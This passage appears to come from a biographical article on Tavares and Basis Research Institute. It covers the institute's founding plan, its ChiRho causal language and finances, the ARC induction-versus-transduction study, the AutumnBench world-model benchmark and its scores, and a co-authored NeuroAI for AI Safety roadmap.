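Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, who both advise Basis, are the clearest links to Tavares's MIT years. Solar-Lezama has also been an unpaid board member since Basis's first filing. The other advisers, according to Basis, are Kevin Ellis, who works on program synthesis at Cornell; Anthony Philippakis of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre where Bingham is a fellow; and the neuroscientist Rui Costa, who led the Zuckerman Institute. Das joined the research staff, as did Jack Feser, a former doctoral student of Solar-Lezama's.

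### A plan for a universal reasoning engine

Basis published its founding document in May 2025 under the title *Designing a New Kind of AI Research Organization*. 范阳 translated it into Chinese and kept much of the English text alongside. Basis dates the document to 2022, but parts of the published version are probably newer. It includes a robot-design project that uses large language models to operate design software, while Basis' earlier page *Our work* lists only the document's other four projects.

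Basis has two goals. The first is to build a "universal reasoning engine" that would let a group of any size safely apply all the world's knowledge to any decision. The second is to improve society's ability to solve problems that now seem intractable. The document includes little about what "safely" would require. The closest statement is a commitment, among the organisation's values, to keep evaluating how its actions could affect individuals and society.

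The technical plan continues the work on Omega. In it, programs represent knowledge, and reasoning means transforming those programs. Deep learning plays a supporting role by approximating parts of the calculation. The plan also treats computing power as scarce, so a reasoning system must choose how much calculation to use on each question.

Basis intended its researchers to identify a general principle of reasoning, implement it in software, and use the software on a practical problem that existing technology couldn't solve. They would then build what they had learned into the software and repeat the process. Open-source software would be the main output, ahead of academic papers. The founders argued that researchers in universities and companies rarely have the time or incentive to turn their results into reusable tools, and that applied projects mostly demonstrate a method or meet a business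 need.

The founders cited Pyro and Omega as successes of this way of working. Yet Pyro came from a company and Omega from a university, the two environments they considered unsuitable. They replied that both systems were incomplete, largely because of where they had been developed. That may be true, but the examples at least show that companies and universities could produce such software.

To keep the loop going, Basis required each project to matter in its own right and to need advances that would be useful elsewhere. In biology, for example, the most powerful instruments usually destroy the cell they measure, so researchers can't measure it again. Basis proposed to combine several kinds of incomplete causal knowledge to estimate what a second measurement would have shown. A method for answering such counterfactual questions could be useful well outside biology.

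The founders also planned to organize staff into temporary projects, each under a technical lead, instead of the usual laboratory structure of permanent groups under permanent managers. Any employee could propose a project, and a small panel would recommend whether to accept it. Basis would start a project only if it could guarantee enough money and people for the project to succeed or fail on its merits. Most staff would have long-term contracts, with salaries that didn't depend on a particular grant. The directors would keep control of hiring, dismissals and fundraising.

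### ChiRho

ChiRho, Basis's causal language, brings the founders' earlier work together by adding causal reasoning to Pyro. PyPI's *Causal Reasoning with ChiRho* illustrates it with questions about an epidemic, such as how many people would go to hospital under a national mask mandate. A user writes an ordinary Pyro model, then applies separate operations for conditioning and intervening, as Basis's tutorial *Causal probabilistic programming without tears* shows in code. ChiRho can keep the actual and counterfactual worlds side by side. In *Typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programming*, labels mark where a user may intervene, and the system tracks which values differ between the two worlds. Omega needed a new kind of language to do this, whereas ChiRho works inside Pyro, which many researchers already use. Basis still calls ChiRho experimental.

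### Money and what the plan depends on

Basis began with most of its money unspent. Its income has varied widely since then, as the tax filings collected by ProPublica show.

| Year ending June | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.00 million | $0.05 million | $2.95 million |
| 2023 | $1.37 million | $1.01 million | $3.31 million |
| 2024 | $0.51 million | $1.50 million | $2.32 million |
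| 2025 | $4.75 million | $2.95 million | $4.12 million |

Basis did part of its early work as a subrecipient on a contract with DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Impala's charity database entry, *BASIS RESEARCH INSTITUTE*, also lists $422,000 from Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give to charity. An early version of the staff page named 13 people and the 2026 version names 30, though both include part-time staff and students.

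The founding document states two conditions for the structure to work. One is that funding for AI research stays "relatively abundant compared to scarce research and engineering talent", which the founders thought quite likely for at least three to five years, or until 2025 to 2027 counting from 2022. This condition matters because salaries, which made up about three quarters of spending in the year to June 2025, are hard to cut quickly under long-term contracts. At that year's rate of spending, Basis's reserves would have covered about nine months at the start of the year and about seventeen months at the end.

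The other condition is "our ability to deliver on our ambitious promises".

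## Research and public positions at Basis, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Tavares and two Basis colleagues published a study with researchers from Cornell, Autodesk and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on how a machine should learn a rule from a few examples. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu et al., 2024) compares writing a program that explains the examples with predicting the answer directly. Tavares supervised the project with Yewen Pu of Autodesk and Kevin Ellis, the Cornell researcher who advises Basis. Tavares also helped analyse the direct-prediction model and write the paper. In 2025, he and Ellis gave a joint interview to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk.

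### Two ways to solve a puzzle

The study used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. A puzzle usually has two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver is then given the first grid of a new pair and has to produce the second.

A puzzle's second grid might always be a row of red cells, one for each blue shape in the first. In induction, the program-writing method, a language model writes Python code that counts the shapes and draws the row. The system tests the code on the example pairs and, if it fits them all, runs it on the new grid. In transduction, or direct prediction, a neural network takes in all the grids and outputs the answer without producing an explicit rule.

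Li and colleagues combined the methods by trying programs first and using direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples. Programs came first because they can be tested on the examples and discarded if they get one wrong. Direct prediction always gives an answer, but the examples offer no way to check it. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

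To make the comparison fair, they trained both methods from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same puzzles. People wrote the first 100 Python solutions and paired each with a small probabilistic program that generates new input grids for that solution. A larger language model then remixed these into at least 100,000 new puzzles.

Each method failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. To check whether this was luck, the researchers trained many models from different random starting points, and each method kept solving much the same puzzles. Programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. In theory the difference should disappear with unlimited training data, so it reflects what each method learns easily from a limited amount.

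The largest version used 160 handwritten solutions and 400,000 generated puzzles. On ARC's 400 public validation puzzles, with two tries at each, programs solved 38%, direct prediction 43% and the combination 56.75%. The average person solves 60.2%. The models beat people on the fifth of the puzzles that people find hardest but did worse on the easiest fifth. The full system needed too much computation to run on the competition's private puzzles. A reduced version solved 19% of those, compared with 36.5% of the public ones.

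Training on 400,000 puzzles seems to go against the spirit of a test of learning from few examples. Li and colleagues replied that the real training data was the 160 handwritten solutions, and that the rest was computation. This reply is only partly convincing, because the language models that wrote the new puzzles and learned from them had already trained on vast amounts of text and code. The paper also admits a more serious limitation, which is that the system doesn't get better at learning as it solves new puzzles. People had to supply the basic ideas in the handwritten programs.

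The study won first place in the paper awards of ARC Prize 2024, a competition built around the puzzles. According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), researchers had noticed in late 2023 that the two methods solved different puzzles, and Li and colleagues then investigated this in detail. All the top scores in 2024 came from combining the methods, while the best entries using only one scored around 40%.

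ARC's organisers have since replaced the original puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%. The 2024 study is now mainly of interest for its comparison of the two methods. Its authors expected the next step to be mixing them more closely, for example by writing programs whose basic operations are themselves neural networks.

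### Autumn, a language for small worlds

Tavares's other main project of this period tests the kind of learning people do when they press an unfamiliar device's buttons, wait, and start again. The original ARC puzzles don't allow this, because they don't respond to the solver.

It uses Autumn, a programming language for small worlds on a two-dimensional grid. Autumn comes from a 2023 paper by Ria Das, Tenenbaum, Solar-Lezama and Tavares on how a computer could discover the program behind such a world. An Autumn program defines the objects, their starting positions, what they do when left alone, and what happens after particular events. In one example the player moves a grey probe around a dark grid to look for hidden treasure. In plain English, two of its rules are:

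```
when the player presses left:     the probe moves one cell left
when the player clicks treasure:  that treasure becomes visible
```

A blue bar at the top gives the probe's distance from the nearest treasure, with some random error. The player sees only the colours on the grid and has to work out what the bar means.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned Autumn into a test of world models, which are an agent's internal accounts of how its environment works. Archana Warrier led the project, and Tavares was its senior adviser. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

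The team argued that existing tests measure something narrower. An agent that earns points in a game may have memorised good moves without understanding the game, and one that predicts the next video frame may be unable to use that knowledge to plan. Their method, WorldTest, separates learning from testing. The agent first learns what type of test is coming, then explores an environment for as long as it chooses, with no goal or reward and the option to reset at any time. It then attempts a definite task in a related environment, and only its behaviour there is scored. It never has to describe what it has learned, so people and very different kinds of AI can take the same test.

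In the paper's notation, a type of test is a function τ:

```
τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)
```

M is the environment the agent explored, and ξ stands for the details of one question, such as which cells to hide. The function τ turns these into a test environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The agent knows the general form of τ while it explores but doesn't know ξ, so it can't prepare for just one question and has to learn how the whole environment works.

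### AutumnBench and its scores

AutumnBench applies this method to 43 environments, including Atari-like games, growing plants, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results because of chance. Each environment comes with three tasks, making 129 in all:

- **Prediction.** The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end, then picks the correct final picture of the hidden part from six options.
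- **Change detection.** The agent plays a version in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify the first step at which it saw something impossible under the old rules.
- **Planning.** The agent gets a target pattern for part of the grid and has to produce it, without being able to reset.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five AI models from 2025. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic.

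| Model | Overall | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th-percentile result among the twenty people who attempted each problem. The researchers chose that percentile because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, five successes out of twenty are enough for a human score of 100%. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the comparison is between people who did well on each problem and a typical run of a model. This probably makes the gap look larger than it would for an average participant.

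Guessing gets 16.7% on the prediction task, so Qwen3 barely beat chance. In change detection, late answers get partial credit. By the paper's formula, an answer twice as late as it should be still gets 71%, and no late answer gets less than about 20%. A player pressing buttons at random triggers the change within 1,000 steps about 80% of the time, so it would average at least 16% if it then always named the last step. Three of the five original models scored less than that.

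### Why people did better

The researchers' first explanation is that people explore more like experimenters. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but less than 7% combined for each of the five original models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset as before it, as someone would to test the effect of one small change. The models' actions before and after a reset were much less similar.

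This left the models with less to learn from. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of the rules in an environment's program, and the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Models generally scored higher in environments where they had triggered more of the rules, though the relationship was moderate.

The other explanation is that models keep a mistaken theory after seeing evidence against it. Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one environment show both problems. It pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue cell move, and concluded that the keys controlled the cell in strange ways, with "up" and "right" both sending it left. Its notes from this stage record no attempt to wait. That environment changes by itself, and in the test recording the cell moved when nobody had pressed anything. The model noticed this but then looked for patterns in where someone had clicked.

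These explanations fit the data, but the study doesn't establish them. Warrier and colleagues say an experiment would have to vary how often agents reset to show that resets cause better learning. They also tested an agent that had the actual program for each environment, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks. Its methods were crude, and its search for a plan looked no more than ten moves ahead. Even so, its results mean that an agent with a low score on AutumnBench may have a good world model but use it badly.

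Claude 4 Sonnet's score on a subset of 24 problems also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 6% to 26%. The researchers call the differences between prompts modest, which is true of the other two models they checked but hard to accept for this one. No prompt brought any model close to the human score.

All of these models are now old, and ARC-AGI-3 is a better guide to current systems. Chollet's organisation launched it in March 2026, and it also puts an agent in an interactive environment without telling it the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, so it overlaps heavily with AutumnBench. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a special one. Tufa Labs, whose support the AutumnBench team acknowledged, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition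 with 72.56%.

The two tests have different tasks and scoring, so these figures can't be converted into AutumnBench scores. But they make it likely that today's best models would do far better than Claude Opus 4.6 did, so the 2025 results shouldn't be cited as a limit on what AI can learn by exploring. The idea behind WorldTest remains more relevant than the scores. Tavares had also co-written a 2025 paper with Tenenbaum, Chollet and others that called for testing machines on new games. AutumnBench follows that paper's criteria, which require games to have unfamiliar structures, make sense to people, and vary in how they work and what a player must do to learn them.

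### A neuroscience roadmap for AI safety

Tavares also co-authored *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long roadmap on how studying the brain could help make AI safe. It focuses mostly on future systems that act with some independence. Tavares is one of 15 authors, four of them from Basis, and the corresponding author is Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation. The roadmap is therefore good evidence of which proposals Tavares considers worth pursuing, but not of how he would rank them or what he thinks about each one.

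The paper starts from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without destroying themselves, understand what others mean, and cooperate. If these abilities come partly from how the brain works, engineers might be able to copy them. The paper divides safety into three aims. Robustness means behaving well when something unexpected happens. Specification means getting a system to do "what we mean, not what we say". Assurance means being able to check that it works as intended. Some of the eight routes would instead simulate a mind or brain, in the hope of achieving all three aims at once.

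| Route | What researchers would do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model how brains see and hear, and copy what makes them hard to fool | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, and give them virtual bodies | Simulation |
| Biophysical models | Simulate brains in detail from maps of their wiring and activity | Simulation |
| Cognitive architectures | Scale up probabilistic models of human thought | Simulation, assurance |
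| Brain data | Use recordings from brains to adjust existing AI systems | Specification, robustness |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages resembling those of evolution | Specification |
| The brain's goals | Work out what brains learn to optimise | Specification |
| Interpretability | Use the methods of neuroscience to look inside AI systems | Assurance |

Cognitive architectures are the route closest to Tavares's own research. The proposal is to make existing Bayesian models of cognition, such as those from Tenenbaum's group, work on a much larger scale by using advances in probabilistic programming and large AI models. Such a system would reason in a recognisably human way, so the proposal classes it as a form of simulation. The connection with assurance is easiest to see in a small program like the wet-grass model, where a person can read every assumption. The case for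 this route depends heavily on whether anyone could still read a system with millions of learned rules, which is much harder to settle.

Mineault and colleagues raise several doubts about their own proposals. People fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, so a faithful copy of the brain would have these faults too. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, because a copy that got some physical details wrong or had different experiences might behave differently. They also acknowledge that many of the proposals are at an early stage, that detailed brain simulations are probably many years away, and that some of this research could make AI more dangerous. For that reason they say they prefer work that improves safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

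They propose copying selectively, keeping traits such as robust perception and cooperation and leaving out the faults. This requires knowing which features of the brain produce which behaviour. Yet elsewhere in the roadmap they write that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, and that a purely high-level model could miss crucial details. They therefore recommend research at every level, from single neurons to whole tasks. That is reasonable advice for research funders, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can separate the good features from the bad. The problem is particularly serious for cognitive architectures, which work at the highest level and leave out the most detail. They also fit awkwardly with the preference for safety over capability, since a machine that reasons as flexibly as a person would be a major advance in capability.

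### Present role and projects

Basis' *Our Mission* lists Tavares as a co-founder and director and doesn't mention Columbia. The ARC, AutumnBench and NeuroAI papers, the earliest from November 2024, all give Basis as his only affiliation, so he may have left Columbia by then.

Basis still maintains AutumnBench, with playable versions of the games online, and keeps some problems private so that AI developers can't train on them. It is also working on robot design with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).
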